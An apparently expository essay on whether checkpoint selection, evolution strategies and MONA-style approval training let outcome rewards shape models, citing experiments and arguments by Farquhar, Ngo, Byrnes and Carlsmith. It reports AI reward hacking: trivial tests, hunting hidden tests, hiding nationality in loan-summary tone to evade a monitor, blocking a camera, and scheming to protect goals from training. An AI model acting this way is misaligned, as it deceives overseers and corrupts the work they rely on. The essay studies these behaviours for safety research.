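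Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, the player can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, while the best of the standard reinforcement learning methods they tried raised it by 21.4. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on much smaller networks, so it was surprising that a population of 30 was enough.

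Evolution strategies may not have an advantage over reinforcement learning. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on two small models and four tasks, and reinforcement learning did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The margin was usually 3 or 4 points, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6% with reinforcement learning and only 15.2% with evolution strategies. They suggest that differences in implementation or settings may explain the conflict with the earlier study. They also found that a model trained with evolution strategies gradually lost about 10% of its accuracy on an older benchmark, while its weights moved about a thousand times as far as under reinforcement learning. But the objection to view two depends only on evolution strategies working, and they did in both studies.

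*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that for much of training, all 30 variants can be worse than the model they came from, even though that model keeps improving. A developer who released the best of the 30 would then be releasing a worse model. The random changes are large enough to damage the model, but some do less damage than others, and evolution strategies use these differences to estimate which directions are promising. The algorithm then takes a much smaller step in a weighted combination of those directions, rather than keeping any one variant.

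To find out how much the weighting matters, Dailey and colleagues also ran 500 rounds in which they applied only the best of the 30 changes, shrunk to the size of a normal step. The model improved, though clearly less than with the weighted combination. Five hundred choices among 30 convey at most about 2,450 bits, less than 1% of the 320,000 in the mathematics run. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, but the result does show that a model with billions of parameters can learn from a rather small number of choices.

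In a simple model, the weighted combination does better because it uses all the scores, while picking the best variant discards most of the information in the others. Suppose the reward rises steadily in one direction, and a network has *d* weights and is tested with *N* variants. The useful part of the weighted step then has an average length of α, and the part in irrelevant directions has a length of about α√((*d* − 1)/*N*). With 7 billion weights and 30 variants, the irrelevant part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Over many rounds, the useful parts add up, while the irrelevant parts point in random directions and partly cancel. The best single change of the 30 lies about 2.0 standard deviations along the useful direction. Its ratio of useful to irrelevant movement is about 2.0/√*d*, compared with √30/√*d*, or about 5.5/√*d*, for the weighted combination.

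Evolution strategies are strong evidence against the general claim that selection is too weak to train a model, but they have little bearing on a company that chooses once among forty checkpoints. They need hundreds of rounds, start each round from the weights produced by the last, and use every score. A company that ran such a loop on task results would effectively be using an outcome reward, so a sensibly written restriction on reward type would cover it.

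The number of candidates a developer can test isn't fixed, either. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method in which all candidates share the original weights and each adds a small correction built from two thin matrices. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), this lets developers test very large numbers of candidates almost as fast as the model normally runs.

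Comparing whole models can also favour qualities that no single answer shows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train self-knowledge, which depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows. Step-by-step approval is meant to withhold credit for such relations between outputs, so an automated loop that compares whole models could undo much of the restriction.

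On the other hand, selection may be less prone to some kinds of reward hacking. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for the length of its answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a large enough penalty for diverging from the original model. Evolution strategies never did so in their runs, even without a penalty. The researchers suspect that the method favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly, which an unusual hack often wouldn't. But this result comes from one simple task, and a robust habit such as loosening a project's tests might well survive small changes to the weights.

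### Traits that many candidates already have

If a tenth of the candidates already have a trait, singling it out takes only 3.3 bits, which one choice among ten can supply. This is the most serious objection for an ordinary developer, and it doesn't depend on many rounds of selection or a special algorithm.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) show how much models with similar weights can differ. They randomly changed the weights of pretrained language models and found that many of the variants were better than the original at some task. The share of improved variants grew with model size. Most were specialists that gained on one task and lost on others, and this specialisation also grew with size. In some cases, most of the random changes improved accuracy on a task.

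Gan and Isola turned this into a method with a single round of selection. It generates several thousand variants, keeps the 50 that score best and combines their answers by vote. With the same amount of training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard post-training. Keeping only the best variant worked much less well, though it gave decent results on some tasks. Picking 50 variants out of 5,000 can convey about 400 bits, while picking one conveys about 12. A company that releases one checkpoint is limited to the weaker form of selection, unless it trains a single model to imitate the group. Gan and Isola found that this recovered most of the gain.

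Some of the differences were shallow. On a set of school mathematics problems, the 50 variants together answered 86.7% correctly. Of that, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from questions it had got wrong. Gan and Isola suggest that nearby models may also differ in personality, but they measured skill at tasks, not honesty or a tendency to cheat. Checkpoints from one training run may also differ less than models made by randomly changing weights.

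Still, a common habit can also be harmful. If four of the company's forty checkpoints tend to loosen tests, and this raises their scores by more than the other differences between checkpoints, one of the four will probably win. View two is right that comparing forty checkpoints is very unlikely to turn up a one-in-a-million scheme, but the comparison doesn't protect against a bad habit that is already common and raises scores. The company could tell which case it faces by checking how many of the forty have the habit before it looks at their scores.

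## View three: results are acceptable when people judge them first

Suppose the company's engineers read the coding assistant's failed attempts and notice that it often makes one last edit without rerunning the tests. They add examples of rerunning the tests to the training data, and the next version fixes more bugs. Results shaped that version, but only after somebody had worked out what was going wrong and chosen a remedy. The engineers could instead have trained models on thirty random mixtures of data and kept the one that fixed the most bugs, without asking why it worked best. According to view three, only this second method undermines a restriction on rewards, because it lets results affect training without passing through a judgement that people understand.

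This idea is best developed for how supervisors score single steps in training, rather than for how developers make decisions. Most of the evidence comes from MONA, a training method that Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed.

### How MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning

MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training has a horizon of one step, but the supervisor considers how useful each step looks for the rest of the task.

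At step *t*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the episode, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

*I*ₜ + *A*ₜ,

where *I*ₜ is the immediate reward from the task and *A*ₜ is the approval, meaning the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the remaining steps. Later rewards don't appear in the formula, so training can teach foresight only through *A*ₜ.

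MONA allows some outcome rewards. If the last step of a task is to submit code, the share of tests the code passes can serve as the immediate reward for that step, but it can't be used to reward earlier steps that made the tests easier to pass. A rule modelled on MONA would therefore limit how far back an outcome reward can apply.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which quantities an agent has an incentive to control, using a diagram in which arrows run from each action to the states and rewards it can affect. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better by controlling that quantity directly. This requires a path of arrows from the action, through the quantity, to a reward used to evaluate the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is used, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode.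 MONA uses only the current step's rewards, so the incentive covers only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

For the coding assistant, ordinary training would create a path from listing a neighbouring folder, through finding the hidden tests, to the reward for passing them. MONA removes that path, but the model still has an incentive to make a step look better to the supervisor than it is. MONA also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model might bring a bad habit from earlier training or stumble on one that happens to earn approval. The theorem doesn't cover a later choice among checkpoints, because the diagram ends with the episode.

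Short-sighted training can in principle produce a very capable agent. If the approval equalled the total reward that the best possible agent would earn from then on, an agent that maximised MONA's objective would also be the best possible. If the approval instead equalled the reward that some expert would earn after taking over, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. This second result applies even when the developer measures the expert's later reward by playing the task out.

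### The three experiments

All three experiments gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards and changed only how far back the credit could travel.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. There were 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score, so an agent that counts both would gain by giving up test quality entirely if this let its code pass more than an extra 10% of the tests.

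Agents given ordinary training wrote tests that were correct but trivial. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. If the task is to count something in a list, the agent might test only the empty list, for which the answer is zero, and then write a program that always returns zero. Across ten runs of each method, agents trained with MONA earned less of the reward measured in training but did better on high-quality tests they never saw.

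Filan asked why a short-sighted agent wouldn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably had some bias towards thorough tests, although its instructions covered only correctness. The researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. So MONA's success here probably depended partly on the scoring model being able to roughly distinguish good tests from poor ones, and a human supervisor would need to be able to do the same.

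The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A decision earned +1 if it was correct and −1 if not, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and it could score much higher only by using nationality.

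Agents with ordinary training scored above that ceiling, although a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged their summaries. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone instead. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary praised her finances when she was listed as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English. Such swaps greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores but barely affected the MONA agents, which scored close to 0.4. The researchers ran each method five times.

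The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should stop at one box. But it can first push a box in front of the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. An honest route of 8 steps would earn 0.92 points, while a dishonest route of 20 steps would earn 1.80, even though blocking the camera earns nothing immediately.

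With a horizon of one step, the agent learned the honest behaviour, and with longer horizons it increasingly learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also started an agent from a policy that always cheated, and MONA trained the cheating out of it. MONA can therefore remove a trick a model has already learned, as well as steer it away from discovering one, which matters for the habits that checkpoints inherit. However, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, which no real supervisor would have. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good performance without cheating.

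### Approval from playing the task out

The strongest support for view three is that MONA failed when Farquhar and colleagues changed how summaries were approved in the loan experiment. Usually, a language model read each summary and based its approval on whether the summary referred to nationality. The researchers replaced this judgement with an apparently better-informed one. A frozen model, whose weights stayed fixed throughout training, read the summary and decided on the loan, and the summary earned approval according to how that decision turned out.

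The horizon was still one step, so the agent earned no credit for its own later actions and had no reason to start a plan that it would finish later. But it quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to that tone. Swapping the applicants' nationalities again showed that nationality was driving the decisions.

For example, suppose an English applicant has healthy finances but is labelled "reject" in the data. A neutral summary leads the frozen model to accept her, so that summary gets low approval. Occasionally the agent happens to write a gloomier one, the frozen model rejects her, and the summary gets high approval. Training then makes gloomy summaries of English applicants more likely. The frozen model only has to react to gloomy writing as most readers would, without learning anything or recognising a code.

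Doing this could raise the reward a lot. Cash flow points to the wrong decision in 30% of the applications. If considering the tone corrected half of those decisions, 85% of all decisions would be right and 15% wrong, and the average reward would rise from 0.4 to 0.7.

The language model that normally supplied the approval was no better at detecting the trick, and found almost nothing to penalise in the coded summaries that ordinary training produced. But it gave gloomy and cheerful summaries about the same approval, so a short-sighted agent had nothing to gain from matching the tone to the nationality. A supervisor can therefore miss a scheme and still be safe, as long as the approval depends on the supervisor's own judgement. If the approval depends on the result instead, the scheme earns approval whether or not anybody has noticed it.

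The theorem about matching an expert is awkward for the same reason. Playing the task out with a frozen model measures how much reward that model would go on to earn, which is the quantity the theorem uses. The theorem guarantees that the agent will earn at least as much measured reward as the frozen model would alone, but in the loan task, part of that reward comes from discriminating by nationality.

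The result raises a doubt about the original loan experiment. If a frozen reader responds to tone, the summary-writing step alone might have been enough to produce the hack. Farquhar and colleagues checked this by running ordinary training with a frozen decision-maker. They concluded that ordinary training first produces a trick that needs little coordination between the two steps, and later a better one in which the writer and the decision-maker adapt to each other.

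The experiment covers one artificial task, with data designed so that using nationality is rewarded. Still, it shows that a short horizon stops credit from travelling back through the agent's later steps but doesn't stop results from entering through the score for the current step. People can easily assume it does both. The company in the coding example could make this mistake without noticing if it trained its approval model on records of which steps had led to fixed bugs. The model would score each step before the step ran, which looks like approval, but it would give high scores to whatever had worked, including listing neighbouring folders. MONA's rule against observing consequences excludes several published methods that generate scores for steps automatically.

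### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly from safest to least safe. The examples apply these options to a step that the coding assistant proposes.

| How the supervisor arrives at the approval | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts whether the step would help if the supervisor did the rest | A programmer asks, "Could I finish the repair from here?" | Rejects good plans that the supervisor couldn't carry out |
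| 2. Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | A programmer asks, "Does this look like progress?" | Can still reward a single step that only looks good |
| 3. Asks a more powerful predictor | A prediction market estimates the chance of a fix | The predictor may foresee that a trick will pay and not mention the trick |
| 4. Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | A programmer completes the repair and runs the tests | The agent can nudge the programmer into completing a trick |
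| 5. Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | The assistant completes the repair in a copy of the project | Rewards any trick that also works in the simulator |
| 6. Lets the agent finish for real and calculates the reward as ordinary training would | The company waits to see whether the bug is fixed | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced. The frozen model in the loan task illustrates the fourth, since the agent nudged whoever finished the job. The ordering is a reasoned conjecture, and Farquhar and colleagues left testing all six options to others.

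The prediction market shows that approval can go wrong even before anyone has observed an outcome. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and bet that the decision will earn a high reward. The supervisor would see the high price and approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

According to Filan, a supervisor who doesn't foresee that a scheme's result will look good gives it no extra approval, and one who foresees both the result and the bad method behind it will disapprove. The danger is a supervisor who can tell that the result will look good but not that the method is bad. Lindner thinks a person who imagines the future unaided will seldom be in that position, although he agrees that a prediction market could be. Filan also gives the example of an agent that proposes to set up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. A supervisor may correctly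 expect the company or program to hit the target without knowing how. Lindner replies that the supervisor is then approving the outcome in advance, and he doesn't claim to have a general way to prevent this.

### Training a model to give the approval

Human supervisors can't score millions of steps, so a real system would probably need a trained model to supply most of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt to test this on the grid with the boxes and the camera.

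Heath began with results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so the figures aren't an independent replication. Ordinary training ended with the agent cheating in 91.5% of episodes and behaving as intended in 7.7%, while MONA with ideal approval ended with no cheating and 99.9% intended behaviour. The 91.5% may overstate how reliably ordinary training leads to cheating. In the comparable experiment that Farquhar and colleagues describe, one of three ordinary runs never learned to cheat, and they plotted the run with the highest measured reward.

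Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to an intended attempt, and the other the probability that it belonged to a cheating attempt. The approval was the difference between these probabilities. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

This is weak evidence about whether trained approval is safe. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, the agent could barely push a box, so it had little opportunity to block the camera with one. With longer training, it might have learned either to do the task as intended or to cheat competently. The setup also gave the supervisor unusual help, because the classifiers learned from attempts already labelled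 as intended or cheating, while MONA is meant to work when nobody can apply those labels.

### Karnofsky's version

Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* explains a proposal by Karnofsky in which the model thinks in isolation, perhaps with a saved copy of the internet, and training may not span a sequence in which real actions play out. In a small fraction of cases, the developers pause everything before a proposed action happens, and auditors score the proposal, perhaps alongside alternatives. The developers use that score to train only the thinking the model has done since its previous proposal. In the other cases, the action goes ahead and nobody trains on what follows. The model can work independently in the world for long periods because only the thinking that training rewards has to happen in isolation.

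The proposal targets a gradual process in which a model might gain a little money or influence improperly, do better at its task as a result, and earn a reward from developers who didn't notice. Repeated many times, this could produce a model that seeks power boldly and skilfully. Byrnes agrees that the proposal would prevent this. The model would still be trained to make its own proposals look better to auditors than they are, but he accepts Karnofsky's argument that this is much less dangerous than rewarding a model for what it gets away with.

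Byrnes is more worried about how much work the auditing would take. Suppose a model designing an aircraft proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Because the model has no stake in the project's success, the auditor has to pick out the useful question from perhaps a million similar ones that also seem reasonable. Byrnes thinks this would often mean redoing much of the project, and he doubts that a model trained this way could achieve anything significant.

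Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance, but by less. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first. Lindner compares the method to supervising a student, because he can recognise an excellent research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. His analogy works best when the proposal includes the reasons for it. It fits Byrnes's bolt question less well, because the answer depends on weeks of context that the proposal leaves out.

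### From supervisors to developers

Neither MONA nor Karnofsky's proposal covers how developers should choose between training setups. Applying the six-step scale to that choice is an inference, but a fairly natural one if we treat a change to the training setup as the step and the developer as the supervisor.

The engineers who noticed the missing test run are near the safe end, because they predicted that their examples would help from their understanding of the failure. An engineer who adopts a change because a forecasting tool expects it to raise the score, without knowing why, resembles the supervisor who consults a prediction market. One who tests each change in a small trial run and keeps those that work is using simulated outcomes. An engineer at the far end retrains the full model with every change and keeps whatever scores best on real tasks. Approval is then ordinary reinforcement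 learning done by hand, though with far fewer trials.

Even the careful engineers learned from results, which is compatible with MONA's rule because the rule concerns the action under judgement. A supervisor may know how earlier projects went, and needs to know this to supervise well. View three lets judges learn from results in this way as long as the results don't replace their judgement. The line between informing judgement and replacing it can be hard to find. If an approver sees a weekly list of fixed bugs and gradually comes to favour the assistant's usual first steps, the folder habit may gain approval without anyone deciding that it should. Users who rate code after running it are closer to letting results replace judgement, since they are judging with hindsight.

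The analogy also makes the blind search look worse than the prediction market. Filan's dangerous case is a supervisor who knows that the result will be good but not how it comes about. An engineer who looks only at benchmark scores is always in that position, though with a measurement instead of a forecast.

MONA's own development included both kinds of decision. The researchers saw that an agent could cheat within a single step by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. They understood the trick, and a penalty on long programs helped to prevent it. But they also selected the training settings by results, choosing them "so that both methods work", though without tuning them to a specific quantity. This probably did little harm, since a setting such as the learning rate carries no information about nationality or trivial tests, and the two methods had the same supervision.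 Still, the researchers would have found it difficult to follow a rule that required a reason for every setting.

### When developers don't know why a change helped

View three requires that developers can tell whether they understand a result, and the MONA experiments give some reason to doubt that they can. The agent hid nationality in the tone of its loan summaries even in a run where Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. They now think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before their training began. Without that run, the penalty would have been the obvious explanation for the hiding. An engineer would have had a clear and sensible reason to remove it, but the change would probably have failed to stop the hiding.

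In this example the mistaken reason would have become apparent, because the hiding would have continued. A mistaken reason is harder to detect when the score goes up. Suppose the company raises the assistant's limit from 50 steps per task to 200, reasoning that long repairs need more steps, and the share of bugs fixed rises from 40% to 46%. The reason was sound and accounts for half the gain, but the other half comes from attempts that used the extra steps to search for the hidden tests. The engineers wouldn't know this unless they read the newly successful attempts, and they have little motive to do that when the score has risen.

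Results can also select among changes that all have good reasons behind them. If engineers propose twenty sensible changes and keep the ten that raise the score, people have judged every change, but the results determine which ones survive. Those twenty decisions to keep or discard can convey up to 20 bits about what works, without anyone understanding why. A supporter of view two would consider this negligible compared with the hundreds of thousands of bits that outcome rewards can supply. On view three it is still a leak, and it grows with the number of changes a company can test, especially if AI systems run the tuning loop.

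Developers could reduce the leak by writing down, before each run, which failures a change should fix and what the corrected attempts should look like. If the score rises but those failures remain, the explanation was wrong, and keeping the change would be selection by results under view three. Developers would sometimes have to give up improvements they can't explain. MONA has the same drawback when a supervisor rejects a brilliant move that looks like a blunder, except that here the developers have already seen the higher score.

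## View four: planning and goals arise whatever the reward

According to view four, the indirect channels are a secondary worry, because approval, imitation and the way models generalise can all produce planning and goals. Suppose the company closes them all by releasing a checkpoint picked at random, leaving the training environment alone, ignoring user ratings and never retraining on successful patches. Only approval for single steps then shapes the coding assistant after pretraining. On this view, the assistant may still plan many steps ahead and choose plans for the outcomes they lead to.

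Planning is different from having a long-term goal. A model that predicts the next move in a chess game does better if it works out how the opponent will respond several moves later, even if it has no stake in who wins. It plans in order to do well now, whereas a model with a long-term goal would give up some success now for a later result. Models trained on short-horizon rewards can clearly still learn to plan, so the dispute is mostly about whether they also develop long-term goals.

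### Approving a step for what it will lead to

Suppose an AI adds one feature to a company's software in each episode. A programmer scores the feature for usefulness by guessing how many new users it will bring. Nobody waits to count the users, so this is an approval reward. During training, the AI learns to simulate the release of a feature and count the users in the simulation. If its counts tend to match the programmer's guesses, choosing the feature with the highest count earns good scores, and training reinforces that way of choosing. The AI then selects features for the effect they will have on user numbers long after the episode ends.

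The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the general argument in 2020 that short-sighted training can still produce a model that plans ahead. When a model is trained on one step at a time, as in MONA, foresight can enter the training only through the supervisor's score, so the score has to include an estimate of what each step will lead to. A model can score well by making the same estimate itself and choosing its steps accordingly.

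Ngo supports this with an equivalence. Suppose a repair takes three steps and earns 1 point at the end, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ = 0.9. The correct first step is then worth 0.81, the second 0.9 and the third 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to work these values out from the final point. If an approver awards exactly 0.81, 0.9 and 1, a one-step learner will choose the same steps. We can also convert approval back into an ordinary reward. If *M*(*s*, *a*) is the approval for action *a* in situation *s*, and the action leads to situation *s*′, the reward is

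*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum covers the actions *a*′ available next. For the repair, this gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for the first step, 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the second and 1 for the third, which is the outcome reward we started with.

The equivalence alone doesn't show that approval teaches a model to plan. Every scoring rule has a counterpart of this kind, including one that gives each action a random score, and an agent that follows random scores isn't planning for anything. Whether approval teaches planning depends on how the supervisor decides what to approve. Ngo's argument depends on the practical claim that nobody can train a highly capable agent by approval without predicting the consequences of its actions in detail.

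Ngo gives the example of an AI that writes bestselling novels but can submit only one paragraph at a time. It plans a series of paragraphs that make a good novel and also contain pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines how the book will continue, is slightly swayed by the imagined propaganda, and gives a slightly higher score. This reinforces the planning behind the paragraph. A supervisor with a vaguer idea of the rest of the book would not be swayed. But Ngo doubts that such a supervisor could train an AI to build a rocket, because the supervisor would have to approve particular nuts and bolts months before their purpose became clear.

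When Filan (2025) put the novel example to David Lindner, Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could score best even under short-sighted training. But he thinks training is much less likely to find it, because the example starts with a model that already plans to manipulate people. Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story in which training reaches such a policy in small steps. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is mildly intoxicating. The supervisor imagines taking it, feeling good and giving a thumbs-up, so gives one now. Each slightly stronger version then earns slightly more approval. Lindner did not object to the story, but said that the outcome was influencing the approval.

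Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, gave Ngo a different reply. He agreed that short-sighted training probably won't produce short-sighted thinking, but said that producing it was never the main benefit of such training. In his view, a small error in an outcome reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring result, while a small error in a supervisor's approval is unlikely to do so. For example, an agent rewarded for each berry it collects has a reason to take over the world to get more, but a supervisor who saw it trying would disapprove. Ngo answered that a supervisor who noticed could just as well subtract points from an ordinary reward. Shah thinks people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards. He also expects supervisors with AI assistance to be more capable than the agent they train, so they wouldn't have to judge every action by its consequences.

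Ngo's argument therefore applies more strongly to some kinds of approval than to others. A coding assistant has good reason to model the company's future if the programmer asks how many users an edit will attract, but little reason if the programmer asks whether the edit makes the code clearer. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on predicted usefulness, which is the kind Ngo is worried about.

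### Planning inside a single step

Karnofsky's proposal lets a model think for hours before it suggests an action, and trains all of that thinking on the auditors' score. Byrnes argues that this rewards the model for breaking problems into subgoals, inventing strategies, noticing what it doesn't know and working out how the auditors will react. A model would need the same abilities to suggest an action as the first step in its own plan. Byrnes wouldn't have this worry if the model could think only briefly, but he doubts that such a model could do much useful work.

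The model would also need a motive. Byrnes thinks it could acquire one because an auditor judges a suggestion partly by its expected results. To predict the score, the model forms its own expectations about the future. Good expected results tend to go with good scores, so the model may come to want the results themselves. If it gave up approval now for a later result, training would discourage that. But as long as wanting an aircraft to fly helps the model write suggestions that auditors like, training strengthens the desire. The desire might conflict with approval only in an unfamiliar situation, and a sufficiently capable model could succeed the first time it acted on the desire, before training could correct it.

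On this view, a model might have goals about the world outside its isolated thinking periods even though no reward has ever depended on what happens there. Byrnes compares this to people who suspect that we live in a simulation. None of them has ever gained anything by affecting the world outside the simulation, but some still think about how they might.

Karnofsky accepts that a model could pick up dangerous goals in this way, but considers this noticeably less likely than a problem caused by directly rewarding a model for pursuing unintended results. He also thinks there is a significant chance that such goals won't cause trouble under his proposal. Neither man has measured how likely such goals are. Byrnes warns that his reasoning assumes future systems will learn much as he thinks the brain does, by reinforcement with an internal model of the world, and that it may not apply to language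 models. He would mostly share Karnofsky's optimism about a system that learned almost entirely by imitating human writing, but he doubts this method can produce a very powerful system.

### Goals from imitation and simplicity

A coding assistant's language model is trained to imitate an enormous amount of human writing before the assistant receives any approval. This pretraining scores the model on predicting the next token, but *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 essay, explains why it also trains the model to prepare for later tokens. The model can reuse what it computes at one token when it predicts later ones, and training adjusts that computation to improve both the next prediction and the later ones. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model starts retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is".

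The essay also describes informal experiments at the AI company Conjecture. Researchers trained four ordinary models and four in which they blocked this kind of preparation, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The block barely hurt performance at the smallest size but hurt it more as model size increased. The essay gives no figures and says the experiments shouldn't be treated as strong evidence, but they suggest that larger models benefit more from preparing ahead.

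None of this gives a model a reason to influence the world, because it learns from existing text, which its predictions can't change. But it may imitate people who do want to influence the world. If a user asks how Elon Musk would run a business, a good enough imitator will produce decisions that serve long-term aims, even though no reward favoured those aims. The essay distinguishes the simulated person, who seeks power, from the model, which doesn't. That distinction offers little protection if somebody connects the model to tools that carry out the decisions. It also becomes less clear when developers train on text that models wrote, because the data then depends partly on what earlier models did.

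Farquhar and colleagues likewise claim only that MONA removes one incentive. They write that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, the model may pursue reward hacks that MONA training doesn't directly encourage.

A long-term goal may also be simpler to represent than a short-term one. The goal "collect stamps" needs no date, while "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight" does. If both lead to the same behaviour during a one-day episode, they earn the same reward, and training may produce the simpler one. Developers benefit from the same tendency when a model learns to follow instructions in general, instead of learning one rule for poems and another for questions. But a goal that is short in English isn't necessarily easy to encode in a network's weights, so this is a reason to expect long-term goals, but we can't tell from it how common they would be.

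In one scenario, a short-term reward favours a long-term goal. Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting stamps of any colour but wants only blue ones. It passes up other colours and earns less reward, so training changes it. A model that also cared about blue stamps next year, and understood that training could change what it wants, would collect every colour for now to protect its preference. It would earn more reward, so gradient descent could strengthen its concern for the future. The scenario requires a model that understands its own training, and strengthening that concern would have to be easier for gradient descent than making the model want all stamps.

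Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. He thinks training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode, even if the training uses short episodes designed to teach long-term optimisation. Training a model on approval for far-sighted steps seems to fit that description, so a one-step horizon may not remove the risk.

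### What the indirect channels would still decide

If view four is entirely right, closing the indirect channels achieves little. Suppose 38 of the company's 40 checkpoints already pursue some long-term goal. A checkpoint picked at random has a 95% chance of being one of them, so choosing by results can raise that chance by at most five percentage points. The company would do better to look for the goal and try to train it out.

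The channels matter more if view four is only partly right. If only a few of the forty checkpoints have the goal and it helps them fix more bugs, choosing checkpoints by results could favour those few, just as it could favour the habit of loosening tests. Imitation also weakens view two's argument that an elaborate scheme has to appear among the candidates by luck. A model that has read about ransomware can copy the idea, and the comparison between checkpoints can then favour a model that uses it.

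An experiment could help separate the two cases. Researchers would train forty assistants on approval alone, each from a different random start, on tasks where a multi-step scheme is possible but earns no extra approval. From each run they would keep two checkpoints, one picked at random and one with the best results on whole tasks. They would then test both in unfamiliar situations where the model can give up some approval now for a later result.

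If about 60% of the random checkpoints and 62% of the selected ones made that trade, the tendency would be widespread and selection would hardly matter. If the figures were 5% and 30%, selection would determine which tendencies survive. With forty runs, a two-point gap could easily be chance, but a 25-point gap probably wouldn't be. Low figures for both groups would count against view four, at least for those models and tasks. Running the same test on the pretrained model would show whether the tendency was there before approval training.

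The researchers could test Ngo's argument in the same experiment by using two kinds of approver. Half the assistants would earn approval based on how many users a programmer expected each change to attract, and the other half based on whether the change met a fixed standard for clear code. If Ngo is right, assistants in the first half should more readily give up approval to gain users, even among the checkpoints picked at random.

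## Choosing checkpoints by benchmark score

When the company picks one of its forty checkpoints, it doesn't change any weights. The benchmark can affect the product only because the checkpoints already differ, and only to the extent that their scores reflect those differences rather than luck.

### How developers choose

The candidates usually come from more than one training run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer with several versions of a new model, made with different post-training recipes or settings. The versions are about equally good overall but have different strengths. Choosing one requires a compromise across many test sets, and a clear lead on a public ranking can decide the choice.

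The procedure varies a lot between technical reports. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes saving a checkpoint every 0.25 billion tokens while adapting a model to long texts. The developers scored each checkpoint on finding specific information in a long text and on writing general Japanese. They kept the one with the best balance, because choosing by the first score alone might have weakened the model's general ability.

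*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text a coding agent has to read. Its developers tested their last five checkpoints on 100 held-out samples and released the one from step 2,000, although they say a reader who repeats the comparison will choose step 2,200. Step 2,000 was the only checkpoint to pass all four tests on real workloads. The final checkpoint also compressed text harder at a setting meant to compress it less. Under view three, these two reasons would count differently, because the workload tests are results, while the compression fault is something the developers understood and could reject for its own sake.

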